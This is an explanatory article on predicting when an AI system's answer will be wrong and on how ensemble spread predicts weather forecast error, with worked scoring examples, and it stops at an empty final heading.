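# Forecasting whether an AI system will fail on a particular query

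## What a failure forecast is and how it is scored

Failure forecasting means estimating, before anyone relies on an AI system's output, how likely that output is to be wrong. Testing a system on many questions gives only its average accuracy. If a system answers 90% of its test questions correctly, a user can expect about one wrong answer in ten on similar questions but can't tell which one it will be. Meteorologists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, when they began to ask whether disagreement within a set of forecasts shows how large the error in that day's forecast will be. AI researchers look for warning signs in disagreement among repeated answers, the system's record on earlier questions, the numbers inside a neural network as it computes, and the system's stated confidence.

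Two systems can have the same average success rate but differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. One car fails mainly on winding roads, another fails mainly in fog, and two more fail depending on a mixture of both. The last two fail in no simple pattern that either condition explains. The owner of the car that fails mainly in fog can leave it at home on foggy days, but the owner of either of the last two can only estimate a 62.5% chance of success in any weather.

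A failure forecast is an estimate of P(success | query, whatever else is known), and the probability of failure is one minus that number. The other known information always includes which system is answering. It can also include the user, as in Zhou and colleagues' formal definition, because the same output may satisfy one person and fail another. The simplest forecast ignores the query and always gives the system's average success rate, or base rate, which any more elaborate method has to beat.

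### Language models and weather ensembles

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two basic ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06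 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs that offer it usually switch to greedy or nearly greedy decoding, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding, which changes with the hardware and with the number of requests processed together. In models that write out long reasoning, a tiny early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Whether a model succeeds on a particular query is therefore often a matter of chance, which is one reason to forecast success with a probability.

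A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time from slightly different starting conditions. The conditions are varied because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in it grow. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one unaltered control forecast and 50 altered forecasts, or members, up to 15 days ahead. The 50 differ from the control in their initial state and in the model's physics, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. The ensemble mean is the average of the members, and the spread is how far they lie from it, usually measured as a standard deviation. If five members forecast 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 degrees for tomorrow, the mean is 16 and the spread is about 1.4. If they forecast 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, the mean is still 16 but the spread is about 5.7, and a forecaster would trust the mean less. On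 average, the error of the mean is larger when the spread is larger, according to ECMWF's *Ensemble mean and ensemble spread*, although any single forecast may be good or bad by chance. Spread is thus a forecast of error in degrees, whereas a failure forecast for a question with a right answer is a probability.

### Four moments at which to forecast

Before the system sees the query, a forecaster has the text of the query and the system's past record. An assessor, a separate model trained on that record, can predict from these alone whether the system will fail. The system does not have to run, so a user can redirect a query that seems likely to fail before getting a bad answer. However, someone must first collect and mark enough past answers to train the assessor.

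Once the system has read the query, and before it starts to answer, its internal activations are also available. These are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, and a small classifier, called a probe, can look for signs of failure in them. Reading a query takes far less time than answering it. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) timed both kinds of forecast on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A forecast from the query alone took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average, depending on the test set, while a forecast from the finished answer took 58 to 230 seconds. The software used for those timings was slow at writing answers. With faster software and up to 64 answers in progress at once, the paper reports 0.37 seconds per answer on one of the test sets, so the time saved depends a good deal on the set-up. Whoever runs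 the forecast also needs access to the model's activations.

While the system is answering, a forecaster can use the probabilities of the tokens written so far and the reasoning they contain. It can stop a bad answer early, though the tokens already written are wasted. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested how much of an answer such a forecast needs. They scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model Qwen3.5-4B answered questions about news articles, a predictor that used only the prompt reached 0.717. Their method for partial answers reached 0.750 after an average of 11.7 tokens, and 0.751 with the full answer, which averaged 15.7. Most of the predictive information in the full answer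 was thus available before the model had written anything, but these answers were very short, and the result may not hold for long ones.

After the system has answered, but before anyone relies on the answer, the forecaster can use the whole answer. It can also ask the model whether the answer is right, or have the model answer several more times and compare the results. This requires generating at least one full answer, and comparison requires several. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on a set of conversational questions, the methods that compare answers used about 196 tokens per question, against 19 for a single answer. Those methods scored slightly higher on the news questions, at 0.761 and 0.766. Ni and colleagues found a larger gain from waiting for the answer, with AUROC rising from 0.785 to 0.884 in mathematics and from 0.650 to 0.725 on factual questions. They caution that the two predictors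 also differed in their training, so the answer may not account for the whole difference.

An ideal forecast never gets worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but a real predictor's forecast can. What is being estimated also changes once the model has answered. Before then, every possible answer to a query gets the same forecast, so if the model is right on six attempts out of ten, the best forecast is 0.6. Afterwards, a forecaster can try to judge whether the particular answer is correct. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that some researchers use "uncertainty" only for the query and "confidence" only for the particular response, while others use the two interchangeably, so readers comparing results have to check which one each study measured.

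An attempt can be right, wrong or unfinished, because operators usually limit how many tokens an answer may take and a model can reach the limit before it answers. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B produced all three outcomes on one question, the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens, and a third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096. Accuracy among finished answers can mislead because a tighter limit changes which answers finish. For a user who needs a result within the limit, the chance of success is the chance of finishing multiplied by the chance that a finished answer is correct.

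### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten queries a probability of success, and a system then answers them and gets six right. The table lists the queries from highest forecast to lowest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Query | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Accuracy on this row and all above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 100% |
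| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | 100% |
| C | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 | 100% |
| D | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 | 75% |
| E | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 | 80% |
| F | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 | 83% |
| G | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 71% |
| H | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 | 63% |
| I | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 | 67% |
| J | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | 60% |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Checking this requires grouping similar forecasts. Queries A to E have an average forecast of 0.80, and four of the five succeeded. Queries F to J average 0.40, and two of the five succeeded. Both groups match exactly, so the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and frequency weighted by group size, is zero. That figure depends on the grouping. Queries A to C alone average 0.88 and all succeeded, a gap of 0.12. Ten queries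 are also far too few to measure calibration with any confidence. If five queries each have a true 80% chance of success, exactly four will succeed only 41% of the time.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures, and AUROC measures it. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Three successes outrank the failed query D, five outrank G, five outrank H and all six outrank J, so 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.79. A tie would count as half. Only the order matters, so halving every forecast in the table would not change the AUROC. Chance in the outcomes limits how close to 1 even a perfect forecaster could come.

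The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, here 1.765 / 10, or about 0.18, and lower is better. If a query's true chance of success is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by misreporting the probability. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper. The forecaster cannot control the second term.

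A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate q scores q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for this system. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the same strategy scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and this is half the 0.18 in the example, even though the forecast gives no information about any single query. The usual remedy is a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base rate's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who always states the base rate, and negative for anything worse than that. Here it is 1 − 0.1765/0.24, or 0.26. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for failure forecasts, uses a variant by Robert Winkler that scales forecasts above and below the base rate separately. This variant also gives 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for the base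 rate, and it comes to 0.29 on the ten queries.

Unlike these measures, the accuracy-rejection curve shows how much work the system can safely do. It plots the system's accuracy on the queries it keeps against the share it rejects, with the lowest forecasts rejected first. The last column of the table gives the curve from the bottom up, with accuracy at 60% when nothing is rejected, 83% after the four lowest are rejected, and 100% after seven are. The curve can dip, as it does here to 75% when only the four highest forecasts remain, because one of them is for the failed query D. The curve also shows the largest share of queries the system can keep while holding errors within a given tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, it can keep six of the ten queries here, with one error among the six. At 10% or 5%, it can keep three. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the outcomes, as here, makes the result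 look better than it would in real use, where the cut-off has to be chosen first.

The curve measures the system and the forecaster together because neither one's performance alone shows how useful the system is. A system that always fails is easy to forecast but useless, and a more accurate system can be less useful if its failures are harder to predict. In an illustration by Pacchiardi and colleagues, one system is right 66% of the time and its forecaster has a Brier score of 0.132, while another is right only 50% of the time but its forecaster scores 0.029. At low error tolerances, the less accurate system can keep more of its queries because its forecaster predicts failures better.

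### Calibrated but useless, well ranked but wrong

Comparing the original forecaster, labelled "informed", with two others on the same ten queries shows why no single score is enough. The base-rate forecaster states 0.60 for every query. The overconfident forecaster ranks the queries in the same order as the table above but states 0.99 for A, 0.98 for B and so on down to 0.90 for J.

| | Informed | Base-rate | Overconfident |
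|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.26 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Share kept at 20% error tolerance | 60% | 0% | 60% |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated because it gives every query a 60% chance of success and 60% of queries succeed. Its forecast can help someone decide whether to use the system at all, but it gives them no reason to reject one query before another. A user who tolerates at most 20% errors can only keep every answer, with 40% errors, or keep none.

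The overconfident forecaster has a worse Brier score than the base-rate forecaster, and its stated probabilities can mislead a user who takes them literally. A rule of accepting any answer with a probability above 0.80 would accept all ten, including four wrong ones, whereas the same rule applied to the informed forecaster would accept only A and B, both right. But the overconfident forecaster ranks the queries as well as the informed one does, and a cut-off of 0.94 on its probabilities keeps the same six queries as a cut-off of 0.60 on the informed forecaster's. With enough past outcomes from queries like the ones to come, an analyst can replace each stated probability with the success rate observed at that probability and recover most of the lost value. A user without such outcomes has to take the stated probabilities as they are. This correction can't help the base-rate forecaster, because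 it gives every query the same probability.

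## How well ensemble spread predicts the error of a weather forecast

Weather forecasts go wrong much faster on some days than on others. *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993) found that some regional forecasts stayed close to the real weather pattern for more than a week, while others lost all resemblance to it in two or three days. Much of the difference comes from instabilities in the atmosphere, which vary in strength from day to day and amplify the small errors in any estimate of its present state. Meteorologists expected the same instabilities to drive the members of an ensemble apart, so that the spread would be large on days when errors are large. This assumes that the forecasting model is realistic enough to reproduce these instabilities.

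In 1987 Tennekes and two colleagues gave this aim its best-known wording: "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!" By 2005 it had become a mantra of the field, according to Roulston's *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*.

Forecasters hoped that an ensemble with less spread would give a more accurate forecast, as happened with Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans on 29 August 2005. In the ECMWF ensemble started three and a half days before landfall, the members' tracks were widely scattered. In the ensemble started 12 hours later, the tracks were much closer together, and the hurricane's real path was near the most common one (Leutbecher and Palmer, 2007, *Ensemble Forecasting*). In general, however, the relationship between spread and error turned out to be much looser.

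### How the members come to differ

An ensemble's spread can reflect the atmosphere's instabilities only if its members start out differing in ways that those instabilities amplify. The simplest method adds random noise to each member's starting state, about as large as the likely error in that state. Most random patterns don't grow at first, so the growing ones take a while to dominate. Until then, the spread carries no information about the day's error, even if the noise has exactly the right statistics.

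ECMWF instead computes singular vectors, the patterns that will grow most over a fixed period, such as two days, in a linear approximation of its model. The US National Meteorological Center (NMC) found growing patterns with less computation, by a method it called breeding. Its forecasters ran the model from the best estimate of the atmosphere and again from a slightly altered one. After six hours they took the difference between the two runs, shrank it to the size of a typical initial error and added it to the newest estimate to start the next round. After several rounds, the fastest-growing patterns dominate the difference, which is called a bred vector.

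An ensemble can also combine forecasts from several weather centres. Wobus and Kalnay called this a "poor person's" ensemble, because other centres had already paid for the forecasts. From 1990, the NMC used the agreement among these forecasts to predict the skill of its own forecast each day. The members differ in their models as well as their starting states, so their spread also reflects uncertainty about the model. A centre with a single model can imitate this by randomly changing the model's physics as it runs. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports that ECMWF's present ensemble does so, and also uses singular vectors and an ensemble of initial estimates.

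However the members arise, the calculation of spread is the same. If x₁ to x_N are the members' forecasts for one place and time, and x̄ is their mean, the spread s is the square root of

s² = (1/N) Σ (xₖ − x̄)².

If the outcome is y, the squared error of the ensemble mean is e² = (y − x̄)².

### Matching error on average and telling days apart

Meteorologists make two different claims about ensemble spread. The first is that spread matches error on average over many forecasts, and the second is that spread separates days with large errors from days with small ones. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (Spaeth and Roberts, 2026) calls the first property marginal reliability and the second conditional reliability.

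The usual test of the average match is the spread/skill ratio. It compares an ensemble with a perfect one, in which the real outcome behaves like one more member drawn from the same distribution. Suppose that distribution has variance σ². The outcome varies around its centre with variance σ², and the mean of N members varies around the centre with variance σ²/N, so the squared error averages σ²(1 + 1/N). The squared spread averages only σ²(1 − 1/N), because the members lie closer to their own mean than to the true centre. Dividing one by the other gives Leutbecher and Palmer's result for a perfect ensemble:

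average e² = (N + 1)/(N − 1) × average s².

With five members, an average squared spread of 2 should correspond to an average squared error of 3. With 50 members, the correction raises the spread by only 2%. Some researchers divide by N − 1 instead of N when they compute s², which changes the correction factor to (N + 1)/N. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes an AI weather ensemble, uses this version. The spread/skill ratio is the corrected root-mean-square (RMS) spread divided by the RMS error of the ensemble mean. A ratio of 1 is ideal. If the ratio is below 1, the ensemble is underdispersive, meaning its members differ too little for the size of the error.

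An example shows why a ratio of 1 is not enough. Suppose half the days at one location are calm, with an RMS error of 1 degree, and half are unsettled, with an RMS error of 7 degrees. The RMS error over all days is √((1² + 7²)/2), or 5 degrees. The table compares three imaginary ensembles, all large enough that the size correction is negligible.

| | Calm days | Unsettled days | All days (RMS) | Spread/skill ratio |
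|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | 1° | 7° | 5° | |
| Spread, informative ensemble | 1° | 7° | 5° | 1 |
| Spread, constant ensemble | 5° | 5° | 5° | 1 |
| Spread, inverted ensemble | 7° | 1° | 5° | 1 |

All three ensembles pass the test, but only the informative one helps a user decide which days to trust. The constant ensemble has the same spread every day, like a forecaster who always states the base rate. The inverted ensemble is worse than having no spread at all, because a user who relied on its narrow spreads would trust the forecast on the days when its errors tend to be largest.

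An ensemble can also have a poor ratio and still separate the two kinds of day perfectly. With spreads of 0.5 and 3.5 degrees, its ratio would be only 0.5, but anyone with a record of past errors could correct it by doubling the spread. More elaborate corrections can do harm. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) found that, for temperature forecasts in the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River, statistical correction could make spread match error as well as in a perfect ensemble, but it removed information contained in the spread's variation.

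### The correlation is low, even in a perfect ensemble

The traditional way to test whether ensemble spread distinguishes days with accurate forecasts from days with poor ones is to correlate it with forecast error. Wobus and Kalnay describe experiments from 1991 in which Barker used the same simplified model to make the forecasts and to represent the real atmosphere. The forecasts therefore had no model error, which made the test much easier than real forecasting. Even with about a hundred ensemble members, the correlation between spread and error, both measured over a whole hemisphere, was only 0.35 to 0.55 during the first ten days and smaller after that.

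Ensemble spread estimates the width of a distribution of possible errors, and the actual error is a single draw from that distribution. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about one day in six will still have an error below 1 degree. The correlation between spread and error therefore has a theoretical ceiling of about 0.8, even for a perfect ensemble. *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* (Grimit and Mass) reports that published correlations for real forecasts, of quantities ranging from hurricane tracks to rainfall, generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

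Roulston asked whether spread was worth computing, given that an ensemble then required dozens of runs of a computationally demanding model. The study covered ECMWF forecasts over North America through 2004, at 2,911 grid points and lead times of 4, 7 and 10 days. It compared spread with two predictors that need only one model run per forecast. One was the average error at the same place over the latest 30 forecasts with known outcomes. The other was the local gradient, which is how steeply the forecast value changes from place to place. Where the gradient is steep, a small error in the predicted position of a weather system causes a large error in the forecast value.

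For four-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about five kilometres up, the size of the error had a correlation of 0.43 with spread, 0.27 with past errors and 0.25 with the gradient. Roulston measured the error of the unaltered control forecast rather than the ensemble mean, because a forecaster without an ensemble has no mean. Roulston's correlations are also for single points, whereas Barker's are for a hemisphere, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

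A predictor can correlate well with forecast error simply because forecasts are always worse in some places than in others. That doesn't help a user in one city judge today's forecast. Roulston therefore repeated the analysis separately at each grid point, which leaves only the variation from day to day. The table gives the percentage of the variation in error size that each predictor explains, which is the squared correlation.

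| Quantity | Lead time | Spread: places and days | Past errors: places and days | Spread: days only | Past errors: days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential | 4 days | 18.4% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 3.5% |
| 500 hPa geopotential | 7 days | 16.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| 500 hPa geopotential | 10 days | 16.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| Temperature near the ground | 4 days | 14.7% | 13.1% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
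| Temperature near the ground | 7 days | 17.6% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 5.6% |
| Temperature near the ground | 10 days | 19.2% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 5.6% |

When places and days are pooled, past errors predict the error of a four-day temperature forecast almost as well as ensemble spread does, but much of their success comes from identifying places that are hard to forecast. At a single place, spread explains nearly twice as much of the variance in error as past errors do, and more than four times as much for geopotential. The ensemble therefore provides information about the particular day. However, spread still explains only 10.8% to 15.9% of the day-to-day variance in error at a single place, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.40.

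These figures understate how well spread predicts error, because they relate it to the errors of individual forecasts. Roulston also sorted all the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000. The average error rose steadily and almost linearly with spread, over a wider range than either of the other predictors could cover. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, argued that the correlation is not a useful measure of the information in spread.

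Leutbecher and Palmer grouped forecasts in the same way, dividing 192,240 pairs of spread and error into 20 equal groups by spread. The pairs came from 89 ECMWF forecasts from February to April 2006 at 2,160 points in the northern mid-latitudes. At five days, the RMS error in the group with the widest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the narrowest. Some of this variation again came from differences between places. When they divided each spread and error by the usual spread at that place, the ratio fell to about 2.7.

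A factor of 2.7 is large enough to matter for many decisions, even though the correlation for individual days is low. However, it compares only the 5% of cases with the widest spread and the 5% with the narrowest. At two days, errors were smaller than the spread when the spread was wide and larger than the spread when it was narrow, so a user who treated the spread as the expected error would have overreacted to differences in it. At five to ten days, spread and error agreed fairly well before the adjustment for place.

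Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued on statistical grounds that spread should be most useful when it is far above or below its usual value. On a day of average spread, the best forecast of the error is close to the long-term average, which the user already knows. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from perfect ensembles and likewise found the most skill at very high and very low spreads. Whitaker and Loughe also expected spread and error to be more strongly correlated where spread varies more from day to day. Data from US operational ensembles supported this, but covered only two winters, according to NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*. NOAA's researchers therefore ran a simpler model over 21 winters. In three-day forecasts, spread varied most over the eastern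 Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the jet stream alter how fast errors grow. Users elsewhere may have an equally good ensemble but learn less from its spread, because there is less variation in error to predict. They also need a long local record to establish which spreads are extreme.

### Too little spread, and errors that all members share

Many ensembles are underdispersive, meaning that their spread is too small relative to their error. In the mid-2000s, the three leading global ensembles, run by Canada, the United States and ECMWF, all had too little spread after about five days. Leutbecher and Palmer suggest that this was because the ensembles did not adequately represent the faults of their models. If a model moves storms too slowly, it does so in every member, and this shared error does not increase the spread.

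*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) compares spread with error in a set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with eight large-scale variables and many small, fast ones. The forecasting models computed only the large-scale variables and used a formula to stand in for the rest, much as a weather model uses formulas for clouds too small for its grid. Adding randomness to the formula, which otherwise treats all ensemble members alike, made the spread grow faster early in the forecast and brought it closer to the error, especially when the random effects persisted over time instead of changing independently at every step.

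Starting every ensemble member from the same estimate of the present atmosphere has a similar effect. *HealDA* (2026) describes an AI system that produces a single such estimate, from which the FourCastNet 3 ensemble can run. The members differed only through the randomness in FourCastNet 3 itself, so their spread left out the uncertainty about the present weather. As a result, the spread/skill ratio was significantly lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble for much of the forecast.

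Ensemble spread can be much smaller than the forecast error. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports that a 16-member AI ensemble for short-range radar forecasts had a spread only about 0.43 times its error. The ratio was much the same at every lead time, so multiplying the spread by 2.3 would remove most of the average shortfall, but it would not identify the days on which all 16 members made the same mistake.

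Using several models reduces shared errors but does not remove them. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared ten AI weather models and found that all ten shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 59% at 15 days. Some sharing is unavoidable because every model faces the same outcome. Even in a perfect ensemble, where the outcome behaves exactly like an eleventh model's forecast, half of the variance would be shared. The one-day figure roughly matches this, but the excess at 15 days would make the ten models' spread too small.

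The worst case for a user is a bust, in which the outcome lies outside the whole ensemble. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) counted the cases in which the real temperature was higher than in every member, using forecasts from 92 starting times in the summer of 2023. These busts were less frequent for an AI ensemble with thousands of members than for ECMWF's ensemble. Size alone would account for some of the difference, because even a perfect ensemble of 50 members has a 1 in 51 chance of such a bust, or about 2%, compared with about 0.02% for a perfect ensemble of 5,000.

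A forecast can have a large error in its mean without being a bust in this sense. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in England first passed 40 °C, England and northern France were on average 9.35 degrees warmer than normal. Cheon's AI ensemble, started five days earlier, had a mean of only 7.7 degrees above normal, but its members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1. A user who looked at the range as well as the mean would have seen that something like the real outcome was possible.

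### AI weather ensembles

AI has removed most of the computation that led Roulston to look for less demanding predictors. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Sonny-ENS, the system that Cheon describes, produces a 51-member forecast for 15 days in about 69 seconds on one graphics processor. GenCast, an early example from 2023, outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Scores of this kind reward an accurate mean as well as a suitable spread, so a good score alone does not show that the spread is informative.

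In the newest systems, ensemble spread closely matches forecast error on average. Sonny-ENS had a mean spread/skill ratio of 0.99 in both test years, 2020 and 2022. For five upper-air variables, its ratio stayed between 0.987 and 0.996 at every lead time, closer to 1 than that of any other ensemble in WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for global forecasts. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios that vary more with lead time. Its ensemble of starting states was much too narrow, with ratios from 0.43 to 0.68, but after one day the ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. Averaged over days 1 to 10, they were 0.96 to 0.97 for five of six variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground.

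Sonny-ENS also supports half of the original argument, that instabilities drive ensemble members apart. Its members differ because the software randomly switches off parts of the neural network at each step. This creates differences mainly in the tropics, but over three days the spread grew by a factor of only 1.5 at the equator, compared with 4.2 near 50° north. The map of growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability, although nobody had trained the network to produce this pattern. The comparison shows where spread grows, but it does not test whether errors at a given place are larger on days when the spread there is wide.

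*Tyche* (2026) leaves the same question open. It compares maps of spread and error five days ahead for another AI ensemble and finds that both are large in the same regions, such as the stormy Southern Ocean. An ensemble could produce this match by giving the Southern Ocean the same wide spread every day.

Even when the ratio of spread to error is good on average at each place, an ensemble can also have faults that appear when a user combines places. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, made ensembles from four AI models that normally give a single forecast, by multiplying the numbers inside each network by random factors close to 1. They too tested whether spread matched error on average. The main fault was that some members shifted in the same direction over the whole globe. In one version, the spread of the global average at ten days was about 1.8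 times its error. Confining the random changes to the largest-scale patterns lowered the ratio to about 0.8.

A power company may need to know whether two cities could both turn out colder than forecast, which depends on how forecast errors at different places are related. Roulston found that ECMWF's ensemble helped predict this. For ten-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential, the ensemble explained 22.8% of the variation in how errors at two points combined, while the record of recent errors explained 5.0%. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, used an AI ensemble to forecast weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. The forecasts were better than random draws from past years at each station separately, but worse than those draws at describing how the stations varied together. The study didn't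 test whether spread matches error on average or tracks it from day to day, but it shows that any decision that depends on several places at once needs a separate check.

### Day-to-day spread in studies since 2025

Recent work on whether spread separates good forecasts from bad ones has concentrated on forecasts several weeks ahead. At that range most forecasts have little skill, and users want to identify the occasional period that is more predictable than usual. Rupp and colleagues (2025), in *A spread-versus-error framework*, measured the relationship by its slope, which is the average rise in squared error for each one-unit rise in squared spread. A slope of 1 means that squared error rises on average by as much as squared spread, and a slope of 0 means that changes in spread don't predict changes in error.

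With 50 members, ECMWF's forecasts had slopes of about 0.6 or more in northern Europe and parts of the tropical and eastern Pacific. In eastern Canada, there was little or no relationship between spread and error, even with 100 members. The researchers attribute this difference to slow influences on the weather, such as El Niño, which make some periods more predictable than others in certain regions. Where these influences are weak, the true uncertainty hardly changes from one forecast to the next.

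Spaeth and Roberts showed that a low slope need not mean that the ensemble is faulty. A small ensemble gives only a noisy estimate of the true spread. When its spread is unusually wide, part of the reason is often chance, and the error turns out smaller than the spread suggests. The opposite happens when the spread is unusually narrow. For a perfect ensemble, they derive

slope = V / (V + noise),

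where V is the variance of the true squared spread from one forecast to the next and the noise is the variance that comes from having few members. If the two are equal, even a perfect ensemble has a slope of only 0.5. The noise can be considerable. For normally distributed forecasts, the squared spread estimated from ten members has a standard deviation of about 47% of its true value, compared with 20% for 50 members.

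They then examined 20 years of ECMWF temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead, made with ten perturbed members. The slopes differed significantly from those of a perfect ensemble of the same size over only about 15% of the globe, so the ensemble's small size could explain most of the weakness in the relationship between spread and error.

The distinction helps people improve the model, but a user still has to act on the forecast as it is. Spaeth and Roberts give the example of forecasting the chance that a week's temperature will fall in the middle third of its historical range. With a ten-member ensemble, 90% of the stated chances lay between 10% and 60%, but the observed frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. In a smaller test with 100 members and 20 starting dates, the stated chances narrowed to between 19% and 41%, while the observed frequencies widened to between 23% and 36%.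 Most of the apparent differences between the ten-member forecasts were sampling noise.

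## How high a perfect failure forecast can score

The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* notes that even a perfect ensemble may show a low correlation between spread and error, because each day produces only one error from the range that the spread describes. The strength of the correlation depends on how much the spread varies from day to day.

### The ceiling on the correlation between spread and error

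Houtekamer calculated the highest possible correlation in 1993. The calculation, whose assumptions Grimit and Mass set out, treats the logarithm of each day's spread as normally distributed with standard deviation b. If b is 0.3, the spread is between 0.74 and 1.35 times its median on about two-thirds of days. If b is 0.5, that range is 0.61 to 1.65 times the median. The calculation also treats the ensemble as perfect, so each day's error follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals that day's spread.

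The error can then be written as e = s × z, where s is the spread and z is a standard normal variable that represents luck. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. With E[ ] for an average over all days, it follows that

covariance of s and |e| = √(2/π) × variance of s,

variance of |e| = E[s²] − (2/π) × E[s]².

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation

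r = √(2/π) × √[(1 − g) / (1 − (2/π)g)], where g = E[s]² / E[s²].

For a spread whose logarithm is normal, g equals exp(−b²), which gives Houtekamer's formula:

r = √(2/π) × √[(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²))].

| Variation in spread (b) | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 0.80 |

Grimit and Mass put b for real ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5, so even a perfect ensemble would typically reach a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. Roulston's day-to-day correlations of 0.33 to 0.40 look much better compared with that range than with 1, but judging them properly would require the value of b at each place. Pooling data from different places raises the highest correlation a perfect ensemble can reach, because permanent differences in spread between places increase b. This may help explain why some published correlations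 reach 0.6 or 0.7.

The ceiling also depends on how the analyst measures spread and error. *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, by Hopson, Weiss and Webster, uses two pairs of measures. The correlation between standard deviation and absolute error has a limit of 0.80, while the correlation between variance and squared error has a limit of √(1/3), or 0.58. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore closer to perfect on the second pair than on the first.

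Taking logarithms separates luck from spread, because log |e| = log s + log |z|. The luck term has a standard deviation of 1.11, two to four times that of the spread term (0.3 to 0.5). The scatter from luck is the same every day, so a straight line fits the data better than it does before taking logarithms. Van Schaeybroeck (2015) used this transformation in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* to test ECMWF's ensemble over Europe. For the upper air at intermediate lead times, the relationship between spread and error was consistent with a perfectly reliable ensemble, despite the wide scatter in individual errors.

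### The ceiling for right and wrong answers

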